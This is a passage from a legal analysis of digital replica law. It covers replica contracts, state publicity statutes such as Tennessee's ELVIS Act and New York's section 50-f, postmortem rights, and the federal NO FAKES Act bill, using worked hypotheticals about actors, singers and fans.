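Consent can also become outdated when people make their own replicas. Services now let people create a synthetic voice from a few minutes of recorded speech. Makena Binker Cosen, a lawyer writing in the Columbia Law School symposium, argues that control over such a replica gradually moves from the user to the company that runs it, through the company's pricing, safeguards and rules on taking the replica elsewhere. A user may be free to withdraw consent but have no practical way to retrieve the voice.

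### What a replica contract must contain

In 2024 California, New York and Illinois each passed a law on contracts for replicas. California's is Labor Code section 927, which the legislature enacted as AB 2602. New York's is section 5-302 of the General Obligations Law, and Illinois's is the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. They apply to agreements for personal or professional services, such as an actor's contract with a studio, and they are narrower than they first appear. A court will refuse to enforce a clause only if it fails in every one of these respects:

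- It lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union whose agreement covers replicas.

The federal bill would apply to all replica licences and set stricter conditions. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in June 2026.

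| | California, New York and Illinois | NO FAKES Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a licence | None | 10 years for adults; 5 for minors, ending at 18 |
| Specific description of uses | Optional if a lawyer or union was involved | Required, except under a union agreement |
| Minors | No special rule | A court must approve the licence |
| Effect of a vague clause | The subject can ignore it | The licence is invalid, so using the replica may be unlawful |

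None of these laws defines "reasonably specific". Suppose the actor's contract for an earlier film let the producer create a digital replica of her and use it "in audiovisual works". That phrase specifies only a medium, so it would cover the courtroom drama, a shampoo commercial and a video game in which players control her replica. The producer could reply that studios rarely know their plans when they sign, that "reasonably" allows for this, and that the phrase at least excludes posters and audiobooks. The actor has the better argument, because a description that covers nearly everything would make the requirement pointless. A clause allowing the replica "to complete her scenes as the judge in this film and its trailers" would surely be specific enough. A clause covering "the same character in any sequel" is a harder case, because it specifies the role but not what the character will do.

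Winning that argument might not help her, though. Under the state laws, the vague clause is still enforceable if her lawyer negotiated the replica terms and the contract set them out clearly. In California, a vague clause is also enforceable when the use fits the contract and the "fundamental character" of what she recorded, which would probably let a producer finish a scene she had begun. Under the federal bill, her lawyer's involvement would not make the licence valid, but the studio might still escape liability. A defendant like a studio is liable only if it knew the use was unauthorized or deliberately avoided knowing, and the studio could say it believed its clause was valid.

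Rothman also criticizes California's law because even a well-drafted clause doesn't give the subject approval of each use. The actor could agree to a replica in a named film and have no say over the script. According to Binker Cosen, New York's law covers only replicas that a layperson could not readily tell from the real person, so an obviously artificial version of the actor would fall outside it.

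Under the federal bill, a 25-year licence would be valid for only its first ten years, but the subject could then sign another. The bill does not address whether a contract could require her to renew. The version senators introduced in May 2026 would have let an "authorized representative" sign for an adult, which Rothman had criticized in the 2025 version. The committee changed this to require a living adult to sign personally, though a representative could still sign for a child.

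A union agreement that "addresses digital replicas" would remove all of these conditions, including the signature, the description of uses and the court's approval for minors. The bill does not specify what such an agreement must contain. Unions have reason to want the exemption, because they can demand consent and payment terms that a beginner could not get alone. The agreement that ended the 2023 actors' strike itself requires a reasonably specific description of uses. But a union's terms would also bind members who disliked them, and child actors whose union had bargained mainly for adults.

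A licensee could also keep using finished works after the licence ended, on the same terms. Without this rule, a studio would have to pull a film from circulation ten years after it licensed an actor's replica, and few would invest in such a film. The rule is less appealing for commercials. An advertisement made in the ninth year of a licence could still be running in the fortieth if the licence didn't limit how long it could run. A film with a replica of a twelve-year-old could likewise stay in circulation after the child grew up and objected.

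The U.S. Senate text also leaves a gap for old contracts. Where a licence or contract covers the conduct, the text imposes liability only if the parties signed the agreement after the bill became law. The perpetual releases that talent-show contestants have already signed would stay outside the new rules, and state law would determine what they permit.

### A $975 million replica deal that may not have closed

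Replica licences are already part of large business deals. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Khaby Lame, the Senegalese-Italian comedian with the most followers on TikTok, had sold the company that manages his brand to Rich Sparkle Holdings of Hong Kong for $975 million in shares. The deal included the right to build an AI twin from his image, voice and behaviour and use it to produce new material in several languages. *Rich Sparkle Holdings Closes Acquisition of Khaby Lame-Linked Step Distinctive* (Chowdhry, 2026) repeated the buyer's announcement that the purchase was complete.

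Lame's deal with Rich Sparkle probably was not completed. TheWrap's *TikTok's Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* found that on 31 March Rich Sparkle told the US securities regulator that the deal still depended on an investigation of the business and approval from the stock exchange. Complex reported that, under an earlier filing, the agreement would be void if the conditions were not met or waived by 28 February. No filing showed that Lame's company had received its 75 million shares. By then the share price had fallen from about $150 to $8.52.

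The announced terms still show how the federal bill might apply. Rich Sparkle was to have exclusive use of the twin for 36 months, well within the bill's ten-year limit, and TheWrap names livestreams and sales on TikTok Shop among the planned uses. A contract that listed those uses would have a fair chance of being specific enough, but one that permitted any "original, multi-version content" would not. The sale of the company is a bigger problem. If Lame's own company already held a licence to his likeness, its buyer would control the replica without Lame having assigned anything. The bill forbids a living person to assign the right, but it does not deal with the sale of a business that holds a licence. A person who wanted to control who runs their replica would need a contract that ends if the company is sold.

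### When the copyright owner gives permission

An actor who has never signed a replica licence can still lose control of her likeness through her old recordings, because a studio or label usually owns the copyright in them. Federal copyright law overrides a state-law claim if the claim concerns something copyright covers, such as a recorded performance, and the state right is equivalent to one copyright already grants, such as the right to copy or adapt the recording.

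The court applied this rule in *Laws v. Sony Music*. Debra Laws's label, Elektra, had let Sony sample her 1981 recording "Very Special" in "All I Have", a duet by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. The court treated her complaint about her voice as one about the use of the recording, which the recording's owner had approved. It suggested that she might have a contract claim against Elektra, which was not the defendant. In an earlier case, *Ahn v. Midway* (1997), the makers of *Mortal Kombat* had filmed martial artists to create the game's fighters. A federal court in Illinois held that the company could reuse the footage in later versions without asking them again.

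In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2010), however, a federal court held that copyright did not displace the band's claim over its avatars in the game *Band Hero*, because players could make them perform many songs the members had never agreed to. A model won on similar grounds in *Toney v. L'Oréal* (2005), where a hair-care company kept her photograph on its packaging after her permission expired.

These decisions are hard to reconcile, since Ahn's fellow performers could also have said that they had agreed to one game only. Courts seem most likely to side with the copyright owner when the defendant plays an actual recording with the owner's consent, and more likely to side with the subject when the complaint is about a new use of the subject's persona. That pattern should favour the subject of a voice clone. The copyright in a sound recording does not cover imitations of the sound, so a state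 claim against a clone does not merely duplicate copyright. The answer may change if the clone itself can be copyrighted, which Rothman calls an open question. The owner could then argue that it may make new works from the clone, as it could from any film in its library, whatever the original licence allowed. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, worries about this and about employment contracts that actors signed before digital replicas were possible.

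A federal replica right would partly avoid the problem, because the copyright rule displaces only state claims. But the U.S. Senate bill's definition of a digital replica excludes sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has approved, so Debra Laws would still have no claim to her voice in "All I Have".

### Who decides for the dead

How long the right lasts after death varies by state even more than the living person's right does. California protects a dead person's identity for 70 years if the identity had commercial value at the time of death or because of the death. The right goes to whoever the person chose in a contract, trust or will, and otherwise to the surviving spouse and descendants. New York had no postmortem right until 2021, when it created a 40-year right for people who die while living there. Ohio's courts refused to recognize a postmortem right, but the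 legislature later created one that lasts 60 years. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) puts the range at 10 to 100 years and reports that several legislatures are considering longer terms.

Whether a postmortem right exists can therefore depend on where the person lived at death. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but her estate told the tax authorities that she was a resident of New York, which kept it from owing certain California taxes. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the estate's successors were bound by that statement. Because New York had no postmortem right at the time, they had no right to enforce.

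The federal bill would give everyone a postmortem right, including people who never made money from their identity. The right would last ten years and be renewable in five-year periods, up to 70 years after death. To renew it, the right holder would have to show authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years and file a notice with the Copyright Office. Most families, such as a teacher's children, would probably have no such use to show, so their right would end after ten years. For film stars and singers, the committee's version would make renewal nearly automatic, because it counts the commercial availability of an old film or recording as use. Right holders could also register people who died long ago, so Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, could be covered until 2047.

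One argument for letting heirs control a dead person's likeness is that its use can distress the family, as when a widow sees her husband digitally recreated to sell insurance. Rothman also counts the interest of living people, whom she calls "future-decedents", in how others will treat their image after they die. Arizona and Louisiana have laws against some uses of dead soldiers' likenesses that rest on the dignity of the soldiers and their relatives, and don't depend on the likenesses having commercial value. If nobody holds the right, advertisers also have an incentive to use dead actors, who are free, instead of living ones, whom they must pay.

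These arguments support a power to refuse better than a power to sell. An heir may license a replica that the dead person would have hated. That replica would be deceptively authorized in Rothman's sense, though the subject can no longer object. The heir may never have met the subject. Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg, and it passed from him to a woman he married after Monroe's death. Making the right marketable also gives heirs a reason to use it, since estate tax depends on its market value even if the family would rather not license it. The Internal Revenue Service first valued Michael Jackson's name and likeness at $434 million, and the Tax Court reduced that to about $4 million in 2021.

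Long terms also restrict work about the past, because a director who wants a realistic replica of a dead actor may need the family's approval. New York used to impose liability for replicas of dead performers only if they were likely to deceive the public. It removed that condition in December 2025, so clearly labeling a replica is no longer enough to avoid liability.

Rothman proposes that lawmakers ask who should be able to approve such uses and for how long, and that they follow the dead person's known wishes in at least some cases. A person with good legal advice can already arrange some of this. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights in his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years. The federal bill would let heirs enforce the right against strangers but would not require them to follow the dead person's wishes.

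## What have state digital replica laws changed?

In April 2023 a duet called "Heart on My Sleeve" spread online in what sounded like the voices of the rapper Drake and the singer The Weeknd, though neither had sung any of it. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Tennessee Snatches Voice From Jaws of Artificial Intelligence*, a songwriter known as Ghostwriter977 made it with voice-cloning software, and Universal Music Group, which releases both artists' records, took legal action.

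Publicity law gave the two singers no obvious claim. Most older statutes cover only advertising and merchandise, and many exempt songs outright. Tennessee, home of Nashville's music industry, passed a statute in 1984, partly to extend Elvis Presley's rights after his death. But according to Holland & Knight (2024), it applied only to advertising and did not protect voices. Copyright in a sound recording does not stop anyone from imitating the sound. Sheffner, in the Columbia Law School symposium, adds that a federal statute often shielded the websites that carried such songs.

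The gap these laws filled was probably smaller than it looked. In the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, Rothman notes that Tennessee's common law, if it survived alongside the statute, already covered more than advertising. California's common-law claim covers uses that benefit the defendant "commercially or otherwise". But a singer who relied on these rules would have had to persuade a judge to apply an old tort to a new kind of song, and then overcome a First Amendment defence. The music industry lobbied for a clearer rule.

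Four states now have digital replica laws. Under these laws, publishing a replica can be unlawful even in a film or song that doesn't advertise anything. New York began in 2020 with a narrow rule on dead performers. Tennessee, California and Illinois followed in 2024, and New York widened its rule in December 2025.

| | Tennessee | Illinois | California (AB 1836) | New York (section 50-f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
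| Who has the right | Anyone, living or dead | Anyone, living or dead | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Dead performers who lived in New York |
| Forbidden act | Making a voice or likeness available to the public | Distributing a recording or video that contains a replica | Making or distributing a replica in an expressive work | Using a replica in a film, recording or live musical performance |
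| What the defendant must know | That the person did not authorize the use | That the work contains an unauthorized replica | Nothing | That it was a replica and unauthorized |
| Money | Actual damages and profits | $1,000, or actual damages and profits if greater | $10,000, or actual damages if greater | $2,000, or actual damages if greater, plus profits |

### Tennessee's rule covers more than replicas

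Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024), known as the ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It keeps the ban on unauthorized advertising and adds liability for anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize the use. The defendant need not have sold anything or made the fake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) points out that someone who passes on a cloned track made by somebody else is also liable.

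The new clause covers any "voice", which the act defines as a sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether it contains the real voice or a simulation. It doesn't mention digital replicas or artificial intelligence. A recording by a skilled human impersonator seems to fit the definition as well as a clone does, so the singer whom Ford's agency hired to sound like Bette Midler could infringe by releasing an album. Genuine recordings fit it too. A radio station that plays a mayor's leaked voicemail makes the mayor's voice available to the public without permission, and escapes liability only through an exemption.

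The act exempts news, comment, satire and parody, showing people as themselves in an audiovisual work, and fleeting uses, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. Sheffner objects that a court must therefore carry out a full constitutional analysis before it can apply an exemption, which defeats the purpose of having a list. Read literally, the list protects only uses that the Constitution already protects. A comedian who clones a senator's voice for a sketch has to show both that the sketch is satire and that it passes whichever First Amendment test the judge prefers. Judges may resist a reading that makes the exemptions redundant, but the wording leaves little room for another.

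The 2024 act sets no minimum award, so a person whose likeness is used must prove how much the use cost them or earned the defendant. According to Holland & Knight, a violation is also a Class A misdemeanor, so someone who posts a cloned song for no money could be prosecuted.

### A narrower ban in Illinois

Illinois has required written consent for commercial uses of a person's identity since 1999. The state's *Public Act 103-0836*, in force since 1 January 2025, separately bans knowingly distributing a sound recording or audiovisual work with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorized digital replica, whether or not the use is commercial. The ban would not cover the mayor's voicemail, which is genuine. It probably would not cover an impersonator's album either, because a digital replica must be a newly created electronic representation of someone who did not perform.

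The 1999 act exempted plays, books, musical works and films. The legislature kept that exemption for the commercial rules but gave the new ban its own exemptions instead, for news, political campaigns, commentary and parody, works of public interest, and depictions of people as themselves. Songs have no general exemption from the ban, so "Heart on My Sleeve" would have needed to qualify as something else, such as parody.

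Sheffner describes the Illinois rule as covering recordings that substitute for, or compete with, ones the person would have made. The enacted law does not contain that wording, which may come from an earlier version of the bill. The law can therefore apply to an amateur producer's song that imitates Drake's voice and reaches only forty people, even though it hardly competes with his recordings.

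The definition is less clear about whether the replica has to fool anyone. It requires that a reasonable person believe the voice, image or likeness is that of the individual "being imitated". A defendant could argue that nobody believes a song labelled as AI-generated is the singer's real voice. But "being imitated" suggests that listeners only have to recognise whom the song imitates, which they can do even if they know software made it. This reading fits the text better, and under it a label does not take the song outside the ban.

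### California and New York protect the dead first

California's rule on replicas in expressive works applies only after the subject has died. The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) amended the state's statute on dead personalities, which had exempted films and songs. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a replica of a dead personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording now needs the rights holder's consent. A distributor who believed that a producer had cleared the rights could still owe at least $10,000, because the statute has no knowledge requirement.

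California's bill on digital replicas of dead people originally covered only replicas used in a way related to the person's own work, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*. The final version has no such limit, so it covers a replica of a dead boxer playing a detective as well as one of a dead actor in a new film. Heirs cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with California's Secretary of State. The Secretary publishes the register online, so a studio can look up who claims the rights before it starts work.

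AB 1836 also left in place an older sentence that seems to contradict it. Subdivision (o) limits the "acts giving rise to liability" to uses on products or in advertising and selling, and the same section provides that films and songs do not ordinarily count as products. If a court applied subdivision (o) literally, the new claim would cover almost nothing. A court would more likely favour the specific, later rule over the general, older one, but a studio facing a claim would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

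New York's section 50-f protects fewer people. It covers only those who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for money and lived in the state when they died. The 2020 version applied only if someone used a performer's replica as a fictional character in a scripted work, or in a live musical performance, and the public was likely to think the heirs had authorized it. A producer could avoid that problem with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in any advertisement showing the replica. SAG-AFTRA (2025) campaigned for a change, arguing that the law "did not require consent from the family".

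New York's legislature rewrote the rule in the New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), which took effect on 11 December 2025. The act removed the deception condition and the accompanying disclaimer provision, added sound recordings, and extended the rule from scripted works to audiovisual works generally. The old definition of a replica required a performance so realistic that a reasonable observer would think it was the real performer's, while the new one covers any highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as the person. But the defendant must now have known that the use was of a replica and that the right holder had not authorized it.

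Sheffner calls New York's 2020 rule a consumer-fraud provision and the new one a true intellectual property right. The 2020 rule protected audiences who bought tickets on a false assumption, so an honest notice cured the injury. The new rule protects heirs from losing control or income, which a notice to the audience cannot repair. Families now have a better remedy, but the law may be harder to defend in court. Under Post and Rothman's framework, a state may act against serious confusion in films and songs but may not make a film-maker pay simply for profiting from a famous identity. The 2020 rule's deception condition was the part of New York's law that best fit this framework.

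### The docudrama and the new role

Suppose the actor whose face the studio gave to its fictional judge had died while living in New York. Before December 2025, the studio could have released the courtroom drama without her heirs' consent, as long as it included the disclaimer. Now it needs their consent. It would not need consent to use the same replica in a film about her own career, because section 50-f exempts docudramas, biographical works and other representations of a dead performer as themself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains the difference by noting that the performer would have been paid for a fictional role while alive.

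The boundary is less clear than the two films suggest. The second film could show the actor as herself in invented events, such as solving a fictional murder on the set of a film she never made. The old statute exempted portrayals of performers as themselves "regardless of" how much the writer invented. The amended text exempts them with "some degree of fictionalization", so a court may have to decide how much invention is too much. New York also withholds this exemption from live musical performances, so a concert at which a dead singer's replica performs her own hits as herself needs the heirs' consent.

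California and Illinois have similar exemptions, but with a condition about deception. In California, a biographical replica loses its protection if the maker intends to create the false impression that it is an authentic recording, and succeeds. Illinois does not require intent, and a docudrama there can also lose its protection if it leads viewers to think the person took part. In Illinois, a director who makes a replica of a politician look like archive footage would therefore be safer adding a caption, even if she never meant to mislead anyone. A disclaimer may still protect a film about a real person, though it would no longer help with the fictional judge.

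The rule against new roles restricts film-makers. In California, a director who wanted to put John Wayne in a new western would need permission from the holder of his rights until 2049, 70 years after his death. Wayne is one of about 270 clients that Sheffner counts on the list of CMG Worldwide, a company that manages the rights of famous people. Sheffner argues that protecting a dead star's reputation cannot justify the rule, because American law has long held that nobody can defame the dead.

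### Where the commercial test survives

About a dozen states have amended their publicity laws to deal with digital replicas, according to *Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections* (Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens, 2026). Under most of the other recent laws, it still matters whether the likeness was used to sell something.

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), the simplest of these laws, adds AI-generated images and simulated voices to the definitions in the state's 2016 publicity act and keeps the commercial-use requirement. An Arkansas singer no longer has to argue, as Midler did, that an imitation counts as her voice, but she still has to show that somebody used it commercially.

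Montana's law borrows much of the ELVIS Act's language, and Sheffner describes it as modelled on that act. But under the Montana Legislature's *HB 513* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, publishing a replica is unlawful only if it is "for commercial use" and the publisher has actual and specific knowledge that nobody authorized it. The act's ban on distributing software whose main purpose is to replicate a particular person has the same commercial limit. A reasonable person must also believe the replica to be genuine. The right belongs only to Montana residents and people who lived there when they died. A successful claimant can recover actual damages and the defendant's profits, though a publisher who reasonably believed that the material was not an unauthorized replica owes no actual damages.

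The Montana act does not define "commercial use". A singer would argue that it includes a song sold for a dollar, and the ordinary meaning of the words supports her. A studio would argue that it means advertising and merchandise, since courts do not treat a film or song as commercial speech merely because it is sold. The studio can add that a judge should avoid a reading that invites a constitutional challenge.

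Louisiana's law is older. After the musician Allen Toussaint died in 2015, his relatives objected to vendors selling T-shirts and beer-can holders with his picture on them, and in 2022 the legislature passed an act in his name. It gives everyone a property right in the commercial use of their identity, including digital replicas (Rothman, 2022, *Louisiana's Allen Toussaint Legacy Act Heads to Governor's Desk*). One clause does apply inside films and plays, but it protects only living professional performers, and only if the producer intends to create, and does create, the clear impression that the performer is actually playing a fictional character.

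The Louisiana House Legislative Services' *HB 157* (2026) describes a bill that would have created a right to sue over the use of AI to misuse someone's identity for a commercial purpose, starting 1 August. The bill probably did not pass. Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026) surveys the state's AI laws that took effect on that date, including those on political advertisements, robocalls and sexual images, but mentions no such claim.

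The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) amended state law to bar the use of a person's "forged digital likeness" without consent on goods, in advertising or in fundraising. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it took effect in June. The amendment covers a likeness only if it is indistinguishable from a genuine recording, misrepresents what the person looked like, said or did, and is likely to deceive a reasonable person. Kalinowski and colleagues expect courts to apply the state's existing exemptions for films, music and news to these likenesses, even though the legislature did not update the exemptions to mention them.

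Washington mainly changed the remedy. A fake endorsement that looked like a real person was probably already an unlawful use of their "likeness". But a defendant who uses a forged likeness must now pay for noneconomic harm, in addition to a $3,000 civil penalty, actual damages and profits. Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) interprets noneconomic harm to include humiliation. Damages for such harm help people whose likeness has no market value, as the fixed sum in California's section 3344 was meant to do. The plaintiff need not live in Washington if the use happened there, although Kalinowski and colleagues consider laws with such wide reach constitutionally suspect.

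Hawaii's governor signed a bill on deepfakes in July 2026. According to Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'* (2026), the bill targets technology that imitates a person's voice, face or likeness, and the harms include identity theft, fraud and election interference. Sheffner counts at least twelve states, including Texas and Ohio, where lawmakers proposed replica rules for expressive works in 2024 or 2025 but had not enacted them.

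### One song under three laws

Suppose a fan writes a love song, has software sing it in the voice of a famous living singer, and posts it with "AI version" in the title. The fan charges nothing, and the page has no advertising.

The song violates the text of Tennessee's statute because the fan made a simulation of the singer's voice available to the public, knowing that she had not agreed. Neither the label nor the lack of income matters. A love song does not comment on her or parody her, and the exemption for showing people as themselves covers audiovisual works, not audio files. The fan would have to rely on the First Amendment directly, and could argue that a song is fully protected speech and that this one took no work from the singer. She could reply that thousands of free songs like it would take work from her. No court seems to have weighed those arguments under the new laws, since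 Sheffner, writing in 2026, knew of no lawsuit under any of their replica provisions. Even if the singer won, she might have little loss to prove, and an order to take the song down could matter more to her than damages.

New York would probably allow the same song. Sections 50 and 51 protect a living person's voice only against use for advertising or trade, and the fan is using it for neither. If the fan used the song to promote a clothing line, the singer could sue. If she died while living in New York, her heirs could sue over the song even if the fan promoted nothing with it, because section 50-f now covers sound recordings and does not require a commercial purpose. They would recover at least $2,000 if the fan kept the song up knowing they had not approved it.

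California's answer for a living singer is uncertain. AB 1836 does not apply until she is dead, and section 3344 does not apply because the fan is not selling or advertising anything. She would have to use the common law and argue that the fan benefited from the attention the song attracted. *Midler* would help her less than it seems to, because the imitation in that case was made to sell a product. If the court accepted her argument, the fan would invoke the transformative use test and point to the new words and melody. A judge who considered the whole song might accept that defense, but one who considered only the voice, as the court in *Hart* considered only the quarterback's figure, would find that the fan had not changed it.

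## What would the federal NO FAKES Act change?

Whether the singer can sue over the fan's song currently depends on which state's law applies. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would give her a claim in every state. She could recover at least $5,000 without proving that she lost money. Putting "AI version" in the song's title would not protect the fan, but the fan could still argue that the First Amendment does.

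### From a discussion draft to the Senate calendar

Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis, two Democrats and two Republicans, circulated a discussion draft in October 2023, six months after "Heart on My Sleeve" appeared. They introduced a bill in July 2024 and another in April 2025, but Congress passed neither. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the May 2026 version as the fourth and the most likely so far to pass.

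On 31 July 2024, the day the senators introduced their first bill, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on digital replicas. It concluded that existing law left serious gaps and that Congress should fill them with a new federal right. The current bill follows most of its advice:

| | Copyright Office, 2024 | NO FAKES Act, as reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone | Everyone |
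| Forbidden act | Distributing a replica, not creating one | Making a replica available to the public |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge or deliberate avoidance of it |
| Lifetime transfers | Licences only | Licences only |
| Free speech | Courts weigh several factors in each case | A list of exclusions |
| State law | States may give more protection | Displaces many newer state claims |

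The Office preferred a balancing approach because it thought fixed exemptions would be less flexible. A fixed list is more predictable for a film-maker whose project clearly fits it, but less helpful to someone whose use the drafters did not foresee.

Coons, Blackburn and their colleagues introduced the current Senate bill, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. On 18 June the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's text and approved the new version by voice vote, and on 24 June the bill went onto the Senate's calendar. The House companion, H.R. 8915, has ten sponsors from both parties. In August the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed no action on it after its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 20 May. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

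### What would count as a replica

Under the substitute that the U.S. Senate committee reported, a digital replica must be "newly created", "computer-generated" and "highly realistic", and it must show a voice or face that people can identify. Each of these requirements narrows what the definition covers.

"Newly created" and "computer-generated" exclude genuine recordings and human mimics, so the bill, unlike Tennessee's statute, would not cover the mayor's voicemail or an album by Midler's imitator. "Highly realistic" excludes cartoons and Samsung's robot in a wig. The bill does not define that phrase, so courts would have to decide how far a game character can depart from a photograph and still qualify.

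The voice or face must be "readily identifiable", meaning that people can recognise whose it is, even if nobody mistakes the replica for a real recording. A video that opens with a notice that software made it is still a replica if viewers can tell whom it shows, and the bill separately provides that such a notice is no defence. The bill does not cover names, signatures or catchphrases, so state publicity law and trademark law would still govern PlayVision's use of the nickname Bron. PlayVision's locker-room figure, however, would easily fit the federal definition.

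The replica must also appear in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The definition covers works in which the person never performed or appeared. It also covers real performances or appearances if a change materially alters their "fundamental character". Editing an interview so that the guest appears to confess to a crime would meet that test, but correcting its colour would not.

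Dubbing is a harder case. Suppose a studio uses software to make an actor speak Spanish in her own voice, with her lips moving to match. The studio would argue that the scene, the emotion and the meaning are all hers. She could answer that she never spoke those words and that the audience is hearing a performance she did not give. The bill gives courts little guidance for choosing between these arguments, so a careful studio would cover dubbing in her contract.

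### A right for the eighth grader as well as the star

The act would give every person, living or dead, the right to authorize replicas of their voice or visual likeness, whether or not the likeness has ever earned money. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), Coons says the bill is for both Tom Hanks and "an 8th grader in Wilmington." The announcement cites a Baltimore case in which police arrested a high school's athletic director for allegedly using AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks.

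That principal could probably sue for defamation already. The bill would do more to help a teacher whose pupil posts a realistic fake video of him ranting in class. Under state law, the teacher may have to argue that attention from classmates counts as a benefit to the pupil. Under the federal bill, he would only need to show that the pupil published a replica and knew the teacher had not agreed to it, although the pupil could still defend the video as satire.

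A company such as a record label could also bring its own claim over a replica of an artist if it has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute recordings of their performances. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) compares this to the label provision in Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The bill would not require a label to ask the artist first, so the singer's label could sue over the fan's love song even if she liked it and did not want to sue.

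### Publishing a replica, and knowing it

The 2024 bill would have made it unlawful to produce a replica without consent, even if only the maker saw it. The sponsors have since dropped that clause. The reported text forbids the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of an unauthorized replica, or otherwise making one available to the public. It also forbids supplying certain tools for making replicas. Under this text, the courtroom drama's producers could generate their judge, edit her scenes and show them to one another without liability. The actor would have a claim once they released the film. California's law on dead personalities is stricter because it covers anyone who produces a replica in an expressive work.

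This change protects people who experiment in private and makes the law easier to enforce, because no one can police what people do on their own computers. It also means a person can do little to stop a replica before it causes damage. An actor who learned of the film during editing could warn the studio, but the bill gives her no claim until the public can see her replica.

The word "public" also limits what the bill could do about fraud. Blackburn has defended the bill as a tool against online scams, and it would cover a fake celebrity endorsement of a worthless investment on social media. But if a criminal clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money, only one person hears the replica. Read naturally, the text does not cover that call, so the grandmother and the police would have to rely on fraud law.

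Except for hosts handling their users' material, people would be liable only if they actually knew, or willfully avoided knowing, that the material was a replica and that its use was unauthorized, so carelessness would not be enough. The bill does not define willful avoidance, but in a patent case involving a similar idea, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Under that standard, a radio station that played a convincing clone sent in by a promoter would not be liable, but it probably would be if its manager suspected the song was fake and told the staff not to ask the singer's label.

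The defendant must know that permission was missing, but need not know that the law required it. The fan who believes that free songs are always legal still knows that the singer did not agree. The committee also changed the wording so that the defendant must know about the use rather than the replica itself. The introduced bill referred to a replica "that was not authorized", while the substitute refers to one "the use of which was not authorized". Suppose an actor licenses a replica for one film and the studio puts it in a shampoo commercial. Under the older wording, the studio could have argued that the replica itself was authorized. The new wording prevents that argument.

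An individual or company that is not an online service avoids liability if it removes the material as soon as is practical after obtaining actual knowledge that the material is an unauthorized replica. A classmate who reposted the video of the teacher believing it was real could avoid liability by deleting it promptly on learning it was fake. The pupil who made it probably could not use this rule, because they knew from the start. PlayVision would have the same problem if James's allegations are true, even though it took the ad off its own accounts after his lawyers wrote.

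### What a successful plaintiff would recover

An individual who violated the right would owe $5,000 for each work containing the replica, and a company that is not an online service would owe $25,000. The plaintiff could instead claim actual damages plus the defendant's profits, if that were more. Online services would have a separate scale, rising to $750,000 per work for those that made no good-faith effort to comply. The court could order the defendant to stop, and could add punitive damages for willful conduct if the plaintiff proved that the defendant acted with malice or fraud, or knew or deliberately avoided knowing that the conduct was illegal. Plaintiffs would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it.

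For an ordinary person, the rule on legal fees may matter more than the award. Under California's section 3344, the loser pays the winner's legal fees. Under the federal bill, a winning plaintiff would always recover reasonable fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the court found that the plaintiff had not sued in good faith. A lawyer could therefore take the teacher's case expecting the defendant to pay the fees.

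The pupil would object that the bill has no lower rate for minors or for people who earned nothing, and that the teacher's legal fees could easily exceed the $5,000. A defendant with a good argument about satire might settle rather than risk paying both sides' legal fees. The $5,000 is charged per work, so someone who posts ten cloned songs that nobody hears would owe $50,000, while someone whose single clip draws a million views would owe $5,000 unless the subject could prove greater losses or profits.

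The fixed sums would deter large companies less, since $25,000 is a small part of a studio's budget for a film. The actor in the courtroom drama would instead ask for what she would have charged to play the judge, a share of the profits, and an order stopping the film's release. The order would give her the most bargaining power.

### A face that matches by accident

A generative model asked for "a friendly baker" may produce a face that resembles a real person's. The committee added a limit for such cases, under which a defendant is not liable for publishing a replica if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has not achieved public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value.

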